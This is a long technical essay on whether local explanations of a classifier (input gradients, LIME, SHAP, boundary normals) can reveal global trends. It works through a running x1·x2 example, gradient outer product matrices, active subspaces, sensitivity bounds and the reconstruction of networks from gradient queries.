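# Whether local explanations of a model's decision boundary can reveal global trends in its behaviour

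## What a local explanation says and what a global trend would be

A local explanation describes how a machine-learning model's output depends on its input near one particular input. For an email that a filter has marked as spam, it might be a short list of the words that pushed the filter towards that label. For a photograph, it might be a map of the pixels that would alter the label most if they changed. Local explanations are attractive because a complicated function is often much simpler near one input than as a whole. But an engineer deciding whether to release a model, or an auditor checking one, usually wants a global trend, meaning a statement about the model's behaviour that holds over a stated population of inputs, such as all the mortgage applications a bank receives in a year.

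The obvious way to look for global trends is to combine many local explanations. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe moving from explaining single cases to explaining groups of cases, then parts of the model, and finally the whole model. They regard the reverse as easy, since anyone who understands the whole model can explain a single prediction. Working from local explanations to global ones is harder, and how hard depends on what a local explanation contains and what one means by "global".

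### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier assigns a label to an input, which is a list of numbers called features. Usually it computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. With only two labels, it can use a single score whose sign determines the label.

If each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, a classifier divides that space into regions of constant label, and the decision boundary is where the label changes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) define the boundary between two labels as the set of points where the labels' scores are equal. This boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the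 input space.

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input feature, at one input. Each entry measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using this vector to explain single predictions. In their reading, the sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability of the positive class, and its size shows by how much.

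The boundary normal is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at the boundary point nearest to a given input. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the shortest step from an input to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the gradient of the score difference at a boundary point. The boundary normal is therefore a gradient direction, with the gradient taken at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input.

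The parameter gradient is easy to confuse with these vectors because it is also called a gradient. It consists of the partial derivatives of the loss on one example with respect to each of the model's weights, where the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Researchers use it to trace a prediction back to training data. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dot product of the parameter gradients of a training example and a test example can serve as a score for the training example's influence on the test example.

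A function small enough to check by hand keeps these apart. Take

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 · x2,

and let the label be positive when f is above zero and negative when it is below. The third feature does nothing. The input gradient is (x2, x1, 0). At the point (2, 1, 0) the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 2, 0), so raising either of the first two features raises the output. At (−2, −1, 0) the output is again 2, but the gradient is (−1, −2, 0), and raising either feature lowers it. The model gives both inputs the same score and the same label, and their gradient explanations are exact opposites.

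The boundary of this classifier consists of the two planes x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. From (2, 1, 0) the nearest boundary point is (2, 0, 0), one unit away, and the normal there is (0, 1, 0). The gradient at the input has nonzero components for both x1 and x2, but reaching the nearest boundary point changes only x2. From (−2, −1, 0) the nearest boundary point is (−2, 0, 0), and the normal there is parallel to the first. If the classifier is written with a weight, as f = w · x1 · x2 with w = 1, and both points have the same true label, then the loss depends on w in the same way at both points. Their parameter gradients are therefore identical, although their input gradients are opposite.

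### Three ways to make a local explanation

The quickest way is to take the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this as a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network near one image with the linear function that has the same value and slopes there. A single backward pass yields all the slopes, and displaying their sizes as an image gives a saliency map. In the running example, the linear function at (2, 1, 0) is x1 + 2·x2 − 2. At the neighbouring point (2.1, 1.1, 0) it gives 2.3, while the true output is 2.31.

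A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to imitate a complex model near one input. The best-known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME represents the input as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand, one per word for a text or one per patch of similar pixels for an image. It makes many perturbed copies by switching random subsets off, which deletes the words or greys out the patches, and runs the model on each copy. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how wide "near" is. LIME then selects at most K switches and fits a linear function of them to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients of this function are the explanation. LIME takes more computation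 than a gradient, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain each prediction of an image network.

A local explanation depends heavily on how one perturbs the input. Suppose one makes copies of (2, 1, 0) by adding independent, symmetric random noise to each feature, then fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. With enough copies, its slopes come out as (1, 2, 0), the same as the gradient. Suppose instead that each copy either keeps a feature's value ("on") or sets it to zero ("off"). The output is then 2 when the first two features are both on and 0 otherwise. The same is true at (−2, −1, 0), so the on/off surrogate is identical at both points and doesn't show that their gradients are opposite.

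In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) fit the surrogate around a point on the model's decision boundary instead of at the input. They search for a boundary point near the input, scatter artificial points on both sides of it, and fit a linear classifier to the labels that the model gives them. The classifier's coefficients form the normal of the surrogate's own boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that people are affected by the model's decisions rather than its probabilities. An applicant refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would like to know what would have changed the bank's answer.

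*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to one output. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of the input one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known. Because the credit depends on the order in which the features are revealed, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The scores then add up to the difference between this output and the average one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common ways of averaging over the features still hidden, one that accounts for their dependence on the known features and one that ignores it.

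If the features in the running example are independent with mean zero, the two ways of averaging agree and the average output is zero. Revealing x1 = 2 first leaves the expected output at zero, because x2 is still zero on average. Revealing x2 = 1 next raises it to 2, so x2 gets all the credit. In the other order, x1 gets it all. Averaging the two orders gives SHAP values of (1, 1, 0), and the same calculation at (−2, −1, 0) also gives (1, 1, 0). These values account for the difference between the output and its average, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small change from the current input.

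Even so, the three methods are related. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (the regression form of SHAP), all fit a linear function to the model around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit and in the error they minimise. For gradients, the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. For KernelSHAP, it includes copies of the input with every feature removed, so the explanation is local only in a loose sense. This difference in neighbourhood is one reason methods can disagree about the same prediction.

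### One set of weights, or a different one at every input

For a linear classifier, local and global explanations are almost the same. Its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the gradient at every input is the list of weights. The blog post *Interpretability in ML* illustrates this with handwritten digits. Displayed as an image, the weights of a linear detector for the digit 0 form a rough ring around a blank centre, and the same image applies to every input. The post also shows the gradient of a neural network's score for "3", trained on the same task, at two different images of a 3. The two gradients differ, and neither shows how the network recognises a 3 in general.

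A linear model has the same weights for every input, but its explanations can still differ between inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that when features are independent, a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. An applicant with above-average income and one with below-average income therefore get income scores of opposite sign, even though the weight is the same. Variation between explanations does not by itself show that the model works differently in different places.

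In a nonlinear model, variation among local explanations can carry information that averaging destroys. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates a triangle of points from its surroundings in the plane. The two features are equally important over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the label depends almost entirely on one of them. They warn that such local differences can cancel out in a global view. In the running example, the cancellation is complete if every point in the dataset comes with its mirror image, as (2, 1, 0) does with (−2, −1, 0). The average gradient is then exactly zero, although the output depends strongly on two features.

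### Four meanings of "global"

The most demanding meaning is that one could work out the model's output at any input from the local explanations. A single linear explanation cannot do this for a model that is not linear. The stand-in x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which is accurate near (2, 1, 0), gives −6 at (−2, −1, 0), where the true output is 2. Han and colleagues prove more generally that however well a simple explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least the worst-case error of the best simple model. The exception is when the model being explained is itself of the simple kind. Their result concerns one explanation applied to all inputs, and it leaves open what a large collection of explanations could recover.

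A less ambitious aim is to find the relevant subspace, the smallest set of directions on which the output depends. In the running example, this is the plane of x1 and x2, so the third component of every gradient is zero. The gradients at (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) lie along the same line, so those two points alone would suggest only one relevant direction. The gradient at (1, 2, 0) is (2, 1, 0), which reveals the second. Fawzi and colleagues found a related pattern in a small image network. They used 100 training images to estimate the directions in which the decision boundary curves most, and the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near 1,000 images not used in the estimate. Noise along those directions changed the network's labels far more readily than noise at right angles to them. These results are evidence that the network is sensitive to some of the same directions across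 images, but they don't show how it uses those directions.

"Global" can also mean a division of the inputs into groups whose members the model treats alike. Baehrens and colleagues used a data set of 150 iris flowers to train a classifier to tell the species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*, which shared a single label. They computed explanations from a smooth approximation of the classifier, and these fell into two groups, which matched two opposite reasons for the shared label. *Setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *virginica* has larger ones. But the groups depend on the kind of explanation. Grouping by gradient separates (2, 1, 0) from (−2, −1, 0), while grouping by SHAP value puts them together.

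The sense of "global trend" closest to what auditors want is a rule that holds for new inputs. In the running example, "raising x1 raises the output whenever x2 is positive" is such a rule, and it is true everywhere. Suppose someone collects a thousand inputs and x2 happens to be positive in all of them. Every gradient then has a positive first entry, which naturally suggests that "raising x1 raises the output", but this is false when x2 is negative. The thousand explanations agreed as much because of the sample as because of the model, so a description of a global trend has to specify the population it covers.

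Ribeiro and colleagues propose explaining several well-chosen predictions to give a global understanding of a model, but note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity (fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs). In one test, a classifier separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of a single post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The explanation of one post suggested that the classifier used this shortcut, and the count over the dataset made it plausible that the classifier did so generally.

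Whether local explanations can reveal global trends may depend on which of these four aims is meant. The functions x1 · x2 and x1² + x2² have the same relevant subspace, so finding that subspace would not distinguish them, even though the first changes sign and the second never does. The rule that x3 has no effect holds for both, and an auditor could rely on it without knowing which function the model computes.

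## What gradients determine about the whole function: the theorems

Working out a model's output at any input from local explanations, the most demanding of the four aims, is possible in principle. If one knows a function's gradient at every point of a connected domain, one knows the function up to an added constant. A domain counts as connected here if a path inside it joins any two of its points. Walking along such a path from a to b and adding up the slopes on the way gives the change in output:

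f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt

Here γ(t) is the position at time t, γ′(t) is the velocity, and ∇f is the input gradient. In the running example, f = x1 · x2, the straight line from the origin to (2, 1, 0) passes through the points (2t, t, 0). The gradient there is (t, 2t, 0) and the velocity is (2, 1, 0), so their dot product is 4t, which integrates to 2 from t = 0 to t = 1. The output at the origin is zero, so the output at (2, 1, 0) must be 2, which matches the direct calculation 2 · 1 = 2.

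The missing constant matters for a classifier because it changes the decision boundary. The functions x1 · x2 and x1 · x2 + 1 have identical gradients everywhere, but the first changes sign at two planes and the second at the curved surface x1 · x2 = −1. One known output or one known point on the decision boundary is enough to fix the constant. If the domain is made of separate pieces, each piece needs its own known output or boundary point. The gradients must also be those of the score, because a label is constant within each region and jumps at the boundary, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and carries no information.

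The same theorem limits how gradients can vary. For a smooth function, the rate at which the gradient's first entry changes with x2 equals the rate at which its second entry changes with x1. Both rates are 1 in the running example. Arrows drawn at every point without regard to this rule would usually not be the gradients of any function. Some of the order in how gradients vary is therefore common to all smooth models, and finding it reveals nothing specific to the model being studied.

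### Rebuilding a network from a few gradients

Nobody can collect a gradient at every point, but a finite number is enough when we know the function's form. For a linear function, one gradient gives all the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to a simple kind of neural network. They studied this because a company that publishes gradient explanations of its model may be letting others reconstruct it.

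Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = w1 · max(A1 · x, 0) + … + wh · max(Ah · x, 0)

Each Ai is a vector of input weights, and wi is the weight of that unit in the output. The function max(·, 0), called ReLU, passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is "on" on one side of the flat surface Ai · x = 0 and "off" on the other. The theorem assumes that the vectors Ai have length one, that no two lie along the same line, and that they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Milli and colleagues point out that the first two assumptions involve no loss of generality, because one can rescale or merge units until they hold. The third rules out networks with more hidden units than input features, which are common. The units also have no constant terms, so the surface where each one switches on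 or off must pass through the origin.

The switching surfaces divide the input space into linear regions. Within each region the network is a single linear function, so its gradient is constant and equals the sum of the vectors wi · Ai for the units that are on. The algorithm picks a random line through input space and uses binary search to find where the gradient changes along it. If two nearby points have different gradients, most likely just one unit has switched between them, and subtracting one gradient from the other gives wi · Ai for that unit, up to its sign. After h such searches, the algorithm has a vector for every unit.

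Finding the sign takes a second step. Suppose the gradient changes by (0, −2) as x2 turns positive. This change could come from a unit −2 · max(x2, 0) switching on or a unit −2 · max(−x2, 0) switching off. The algorithm distinguishes these cases by collecting outputs at 2h further points and solving a set of linear equations.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole procedure recovers the function exactly using on the order of h · log(h/δ) queries, each of which returns the output and the gradient at one chosen input. The number of queries does not depend on d, the number of features. The network has dh + h weights and each query returns about d numbers, so no method could use many fewer queries. Someone who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d · h queries. Gradients reduce the number of queries because each one gives roughly the same information as d outputs, since one can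 approximate a gradient by changing each of the d features slightly in turn and recording the outputs.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a cruder method. They trained a copy until its outputs and gradients matched those of the original on a set of images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two bigger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over noisy copies of the image, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference.

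When they replaced the images with random noise, ten gradient queries still produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 output queries produced one with 71%. Gradients at inputs that look nothing like digits evidently constrain how the network classifies digits.

These experiments measured the copy's accuracy on test images, a weaker standard than the theorem's exact recovery. Most also relied on knowing the model's architecture, and gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to imitate a VGG11. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes a later method, MEGEX, that needs none of the original data. Under MEGEX's assumptions, each training step of the copy is equivalent to one taken with full access to the model's internals.

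So for at least some networks, surprisingly few gradients are enough to reconstruct the whole function. This may not help an auditor find global trends, because the reconstructed network would be a copy of the original and would still need to be explained.

### The gradient outer product matrix

Finding the relevant subspace asks for less and gives something easier to read. Averaging the gradients does not find it, because opposite gradients cancel. The usual remedy is to multiply each gradient by its own transpose before averaging. The result is the gradient outer product matrix:

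G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

E[·] is the average over the population of inputs. The entry of G in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for features i and j. The diagonal entries are therefore mean squared slopes, in which positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. For any unit vector v, vᵀGv = E[(v · ∇f)²], the mean squared slope of the function along v.

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, used this matrix to simplify engineering models with many inputs. They looked at its eigenvectors, the directions that G stretches or shrinks without turning, and at the corresponding stretch factors, the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue equals the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is zero, then an average of squares is zero, which is possible only if the slope along that direction is zero at essentially every input in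 the population. Moving an input along the direction then leaves the output unchanged. Constantine and colleagues prove that two inputs that differ only along such directions have the same output and the same gradient. (The argument needs a route between the two inputs that stays inside the domain.)

Conversely, every direction in the relevant subspace has a nonzero mean squared slope. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that if a direction had a mean squared slope of zero, the function would ignore it, and a smaller subspace would have been enough. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span exactly the relevant subspace.

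Constantine and colleagues give an example in which this is more informative than ranking features. The function exp(0.7 · x1 + 0.3 · x2) depends on both features, and standard importance measures rank x1 above x2. But separate scores for each feature would not show that the function is flat along the direction (0.3, −0.7), where the changes in x1 and x2 offset each other. The function depends only on 0.7 · x1 + 0.3 · x2, so a single gradient taken anywhere points in the direction (0.7, 0.3).

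In the running example, suppose the three features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The gradient is (x2, x1, 0), so the mean gradient is (0, 0, 0). The diagonal entries of G are E[x2²] = 1, E[x1²] = 1 and 0. The off-diagonal entries are all zero, including E[x1 · x2], because the features are independent and have mean zero. So G = diag(1, 1, 0), which correctly identifies the plane of x1 and x2 as the relevant subspace and x3 as irrelevant.

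But other functions have the same matrix. The gradient of (x1² + x2²)/2 is (x1, x2, 0), and averaging its outer product again gives diag(1, 1, 0). Its graph over the plane is a bowl, while the graph of x1 · x2 is a saddle that rises in two opposite quadrants and falls in the other two. Negating the first function, which turns the bowl upside down, also leaves G unchanged.

A formula in Constantine and colleagues' paper explains why. It applies to functions built from a quadratic form xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. For the quadratic form itself, with standard normal inputs, the formula reduces to G = 4A². The two nonzero eigenvalues of A are 1/2 and 1/2 for the bowl, and 1/2 and −1/2 for the saddle. Squaring A removes these signs, so G doesn't show whether the function rises in every direction from the centre or rises in some and falls in others.

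### The cost of dropping a direction

In practice few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so one wants to know how much it costs to ignore a direction along which the function changes only slightly. Suppose there are m directions in all, with eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … ≥ λm, and one keeps the first n. Constantine and colleagues call the space that these span the active subspace. The best prediction of f from the kept coordinates alone is its average over all inputs that share those coordinates. With F for this prediction, they prove that

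E[(f − F)²] ≤ C · (λn+1 + … + λm)

The mean squared error is at most a constant C times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. C depends on the population of inputs and not on the model. It comes from the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function with small slopes can vary around its average. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) gives C = 1 for standard normal inputs.

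If we only have estimates of the eigenvectors, with an error of size ε, the bound worsens to C(ε√(λ1 + … + λn) + √(λn+1 + … + λm))², so the large eigenvalues also contribute. Discarding directions with eigenvalue zero adds no error only if we have found those directions exactly. Constantine and colleagues also warn that sampled gradients may miss the important directions if the function varies only in a small part of its domain.

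In the running example, dropping x3 adds no error because its eigenvalue is zero. Dropping x2 as well, and keeping only x1, raises the bound on the mean squared error to 1. Given x1, the average of x1 · x2 is zero, so F is zero everywhere and the actual error is E[x1² · x2²] = 1, exactly the bound. Keeping x1 therefore does nothing to reduce the error.

Suppose we instead keep the diagonal direction a = (x1 + x2)/√2 and drop b = (x1 − x2)/√2. In these coordinates x1 · x2 = (a² − b²)/2. The best prediction from a is (a² − 1)/2, and its mean squared error is the variance of b²/2, which is 1/2. This is half the error from keeping x1, and no single direction does better. Yet G gives both directions the same mean squared slope, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) points out that choosing directions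 by their eigenvalues minimises the bound on the error, but in unlucky cases maximises the error itself. The theorem guarantees that directions with small eigenvalues are safe to drop, but not that keeping those with the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest error.

### From mean squared slopes to the importance of features

The diagonal of G bears on single features. A common way to measure the importance of a feature is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the feature, either alone or in combination with others. For feature j, the variance in question is

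Dj = ½ · E[(f(x) − f(x with xj redrawn))²]

and dividing it by the total variance D gives the index. Estimating this directly takes many runs of the model. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, report a shortcut that Sobol and Kucherenko had found earlier. If the features are independent, then Dj is at most a constant times the mean squared slope for feature j, which is the j-th diagonal entry of G. For a normally distributed feature the constant is its variance, and for one spread uniformly between a and b it is (b − a)²/π². Lamboni and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of distributions, including the exponential.

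The bound implies that a feature with a small mean squared slope is unimportant, but a feature with a large one may be unimportant too. For example, the term 0.01 · sin(1000 · x1) changes the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, although its slope reaches 10.

In Lamboni and colleagues' tests, the upper bounds computed from slopes were useful for some inputs and useless for others. They used a standard test function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten have any real influence. For inputs 11 to 14, the slopes capped the share of variance at 0.014 or less, so one could safely discard these inputs. For the eighth input, the cap was 0.187, close to the true share of 0.157. But for the third input, the cap was 7.98 and the true share 0.165, and a cap above 1 is uninformative because a share of variance can't exceed 1. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016), a later study of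 the constants, notes that the value of this kind of screening, which takes little computation, depends heavily on how tight the inequality is.

In the running example, redrawing x1 as x1′ gives D1 = ½ · E[(x1 − x1′)² · x2²] = 1, which equals the mean squared slope. The total variance is also 1, so the indices for x1 and x2 are both 1. They add up to more than 1 because all the variance comes from the interaction, which counts towards both features. The bowl has the same total variance and mean squared slopes, but its D1 is only ½, because each feature contributes half of the variance and there is no interaction. The two functions have the same G but different sensitivities, so G can bound the sensitivities but cannot determine them.

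### Boundary normals in place of gradients

These results all concern the score, but the label can depend on fewer directions, and someone who cares only about decisions may want just those. For example, the score x1 · x2 · (1 + x3²) depends on all three variables, and its gradient outer product matrix has three nonzero eigenvalues. But the score always has the same sign as x1 · x2, so the label doesn't depend on x3.

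In 1993 Lee and Landgrebe proposed the decision boundary feature matrix. It is the average of the outer product NNᵀ over the decision boundary, where N is the unit normal at each point, with more weight where inputs are more common. They proved that the matrix's rank, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, equals the smallest number of directions needed to reproduce the classification.

The reasoning is similar to that for G. If a direction v is perpendicular to the normal at every boundary point, the boundary runs parallel to v everywhere, so an input that moves along v never crosses it. Conversely, if moving along v never changes the label, shifting the boundary along v leaves it unchanged, so all its normals are perpendicular to v.

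In the running example, the normal is (1, 0, 0) on one boundary plane and (0, 1, 0) on the other. With standard normal inputs, the two planes have equal weight, so the matrix is diag(1/2, 1/2, 0). The modified score, with its factor of 1 + x3², has the same boundary and therefore the same matrix. The normals show that x3 is irrelevant to the label, even though the gradients of the modified score obscure this.

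As with the gradients, very different boundaries can give the same average outer product of normals. If we subtract 1/2 from the bowl, its sign changes on the circle x1² + x2² = 1, which becomes a cylinder once x3 is included. The normals then point outwards in every direction in the x1-x2 plane, and their outer products average to diag(1/2, 1/2, 0), the same matrix as for the two crossing planes.

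### Learning the relevant directions from data

The theorems so far assume exact gradients of a known function, which is realistic for a trained network because we can compute its gradient at any input. It is harder to use only noisy examples of inputs and outputs to find the relevant subspace of the process that generated them. Two recent results address this problem and also indicate what many local linear fits can reveal when combined.

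Yuan and colleagues avoid differentiating anything. They use Stein's lemma, which applies when Z has a normal distribution centred on a point θ with variance h² in each direction:

E[g(Z) · (Z − θ)] = h² · E[∇g(Z)]

When inputs are normally distributed around a point θ, multiplying each output by its input's displacement from θ and averaging gives a result proportional to the average gradient around θ. Yuan and colleagues' method does this at many randomly chosen centres, weighting the data to mimic the required normal distribution. It makes two independent estimates at each centre so that noise doesn't inflate their outer products, then averages these products across centres and takes the leading eigenvectors. Yuan and colleagues show that the smoothed gradients closely match the slopes of a local linear regression when there is enough data. The eigenvectors are therefore computed from something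 much like a large collection of local surrogates.

The error in the estimated subspace shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. For earlier gradient-based methods, the guaranteed rate became slower as the number of relevant directions grew. The price is that one must know the probability density of the inputs, which must be positive everywhere, and the function and the noise must satisfy some mild conditions. The dependence on the number of features d can be steep as well. For polynomials of degree at most r with standard normal inputs, the factor in front of 1/√n grows like dʳ. With 100 features and a quadratic function, that is a factor of 10,000, and it would take on the order of 100 million examples to offset it. (This is an upper bound, and the method may do better.)

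In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study a fitted kernel ridge regression model. This kind of model predicts an output from the similarity of the new input to each training input, and is fitted with a penalty that discourages extreme fits. The inputs are lists of d values, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the true function is a polynomial that depends on a small, fixed number of directions. Zhu and colleagues compute the fitted model's gradient outer product matrix over its training inputs and take the leading eigenvectors.

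Their theorem separates finding the directions from predicting the output. Suppose that the part of the polynomial of degree p or less already depends on every relevant direction. Then slightly more than dᵖ examples are enough for the eigenvectors to converge on the relevant subspace as d grows. Accurate prediction with this model takes on the order of d to the power of the polynomial's full degree. One of their test functions is

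z1 · z2 + ½ · (z1² − 1) · (z2² − 1)

where z1 and z2 are the positions of the input along two hidden directions. The first term is the running example in disguise. It has degree 2 and involves both directions, whereas the full function has degree 4. With 100 features, d² is 10,000 and d⁴ is 100 million. In their experiments with 100 features, the estimated subspace did become accurate while the prediction error was still relatively large.

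The theorem also requires the relevant directions to spread over many features. The original running example violates this as badly as possible, since its directions are the single features x1 and x2. Zhu and colleagues tested sparse directions that each mixed about four features, and took the results as a sign that the method works in more cases than the proof covers.

This result is encouraging for local explanations, because a mediocre model may already have its gradients in the right subspace. But the fitted model in the theorem has learned only the simpler part of the true function. Its gradients can identify which directions matter and still misrepresent how the function changes along them, so finding the right directions is no evidence that the model is accurate along them.

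Some researchers think that networks use the gradient outer product matrix as they learn. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) proves a version of this for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps. When such a network is trained by idealised gradient descent, each layer's weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose matches a power of the gradient outer product matrix for that layer's input. The evidence for ordinary networks comes from measurement.

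### Keeping each gradient with its position

The matrix G is the same for the saddle and the bowl because it does not record the input at which each gradient was taken. The saddle's gradient is (x2, x1, 0) and the bowl's is (x1, x2, 0). With independent standard normal features, swapping x1 and x2 does not change their joint distribution, so the two functions' gradients have the same distribution over the whole population. The gradients differ only in which input each one belongs to, so no summary of the gradients alone could tell the functions apart.

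A simple way to use this information is to regress each entry of the gradient on the position. In the running example, fitting the first entry, ∂f/∂x1, as a weighted sum of x1, x2 and x3 over the sampled inputs gives a perfect fit with weights (0, 1, 0), because the first entry is x2. The effect of raising x1 therefore increases one for one with x2, which is the interaction between them. The auditor's rule that raising x1 raises the output whenever x2 is positive follows from this. Regressing the second entry gives weights (1, 0, 0), and regressing the third gives zeros.

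For the bowl, the first regression gives (1, 0, 0) instead. The effect of raising x1 depends on x1 itself (curvature) but not on x2. Raising x1 raises the output whenever x1 is positive.

Integrating the fitted gradients (x2, x1, 0) along a path from the origin to any point x gives x1 · x2, so the regression recovers the function up to the constant. If a function of three features is known to be quadratic, its exact gradients at just four points are enough to do this, provided the points don't all lie in one plane.

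This approach depends heavily on that assumption. Take the function x1 · x2 · x3 with the same standard normal inputs. The first entry of its gradient is x2 · x3, which has no correlation with x1, x2 or x3 separately. The same holds for the other two entries, so the regression returns zeros for all three. The mean gradient is also zero, although all three features matter and G is diag(1, 1, 1). The gradient still varies systematically, but detecting the three-way interaction requires including products of features in the regression, and the number of possible products grows quickly with the number of features.

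### What different kinds of variation would show

If the gradient is the same at every point of a connected domain, the function is a linear function plus a constant. The explanation at any one point then applies to the whole population, and all the senses of "global" coincide.

If the gradients all lie on a single line, even if they vary in length or flip sign, the function depends only on one weighted sum of the features, as the exponential function above does. If they span a plane or some other small subspace, the output depends only on the directions in that subspace, and an auditor can conclude that changes at right angles to it have no effect anywhere in the population. This can be useful because it narrows the search for trends, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls along any direction.

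If the gradient changes systematically with position, the function has interactions or curvature. When a feature's slope depends on another feature's value, that indicates an interaction, and when it depends on the feature's own value, that indicates curvature. One can use this variation to derive conditional rules, such as the one about x1 and x2 in the running example.

Gradients that fall into separate clusters suggest that the model treats different groups of inputs differently, but they can also arise because the inputs themselves are clustered. The clearest example of the first case is |x1|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. In the second case, one smooth formula can apply throughout. If all the inputs in a dataset lie near (2, 1, 0) or near (−2, −1, 0), the gradients of x1 · x2 form two tight clusters around (1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). One can tell the cases apart by checking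 whether the gradient changes within a cluster, as it does for x1 · x2 but not for |x1|, or by querying the model at inputs between the two groups.

The absence of clusters does not rule out separate regimes either. Under Milli and colleagues' assumptions, a network with 20 hidden units has 2²⁰ linear regions, a little over a million, each with a different gradient. Every gradient is a sum of some of the same 20 vectors, but in a dataset of a few thousand inputs, few might share a gradient, and a clustering method could easily find no groups.

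## What local explanations cannot settle

An auditor can rebuild a model from its gradients when they know the model's form and can choose where to query it. More often, they have a few thousand explanations of a network too large to reconstruct, and those explanations cover only the inputs that were in the dataset. Several things can then go wrong, each with a different remedy.

### Regions that no sample reaches

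Suppose a model ignores x3 until it exceeds 3.09 and responds to it strongly after that:

f = x1 · x2 + 5 · max(x3 − 3.09, 0)

If the features are independent and standard normal, x3 exceeds 3.09 in about 0.1% of inputs. A random sample of n inputs misses all of these with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 inputs and about 5% for 3,000. When this happens, the third entry of every sampled gradient is zero, and nothing in the sample distinguishes this model from x1 · x2.

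By the same calculation, if 3,000 random inputs contain no exception to a rule, one can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the population. That is enough for a bank that wants to know what drives most of its refusals, but not if a rare error would do serious harm or if someone has deliberately planted a shortcut that only a rare input triggers. The population can also change after the model's release. If x3 drifts upwards by two units, the region's share of inputs grows from 0.1% to about 14%.

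Ruling out a hidden region completely requires assuming a limit on how fast the model's gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, then a gradient sampled at one input is accurate to within M · r at a distance r. No such limit holds for the example above, because its slope in x3 jumps from 0 to 5, and ReLU networks have similar jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Even where a limit holds, it may not help much in many dimensions. With 100 standard normal features, the nearest of a thousand sampled inputs is typically about 11 units from a new input, so the limit guarantees only that the gradient there is within about 11 · M of a known one.

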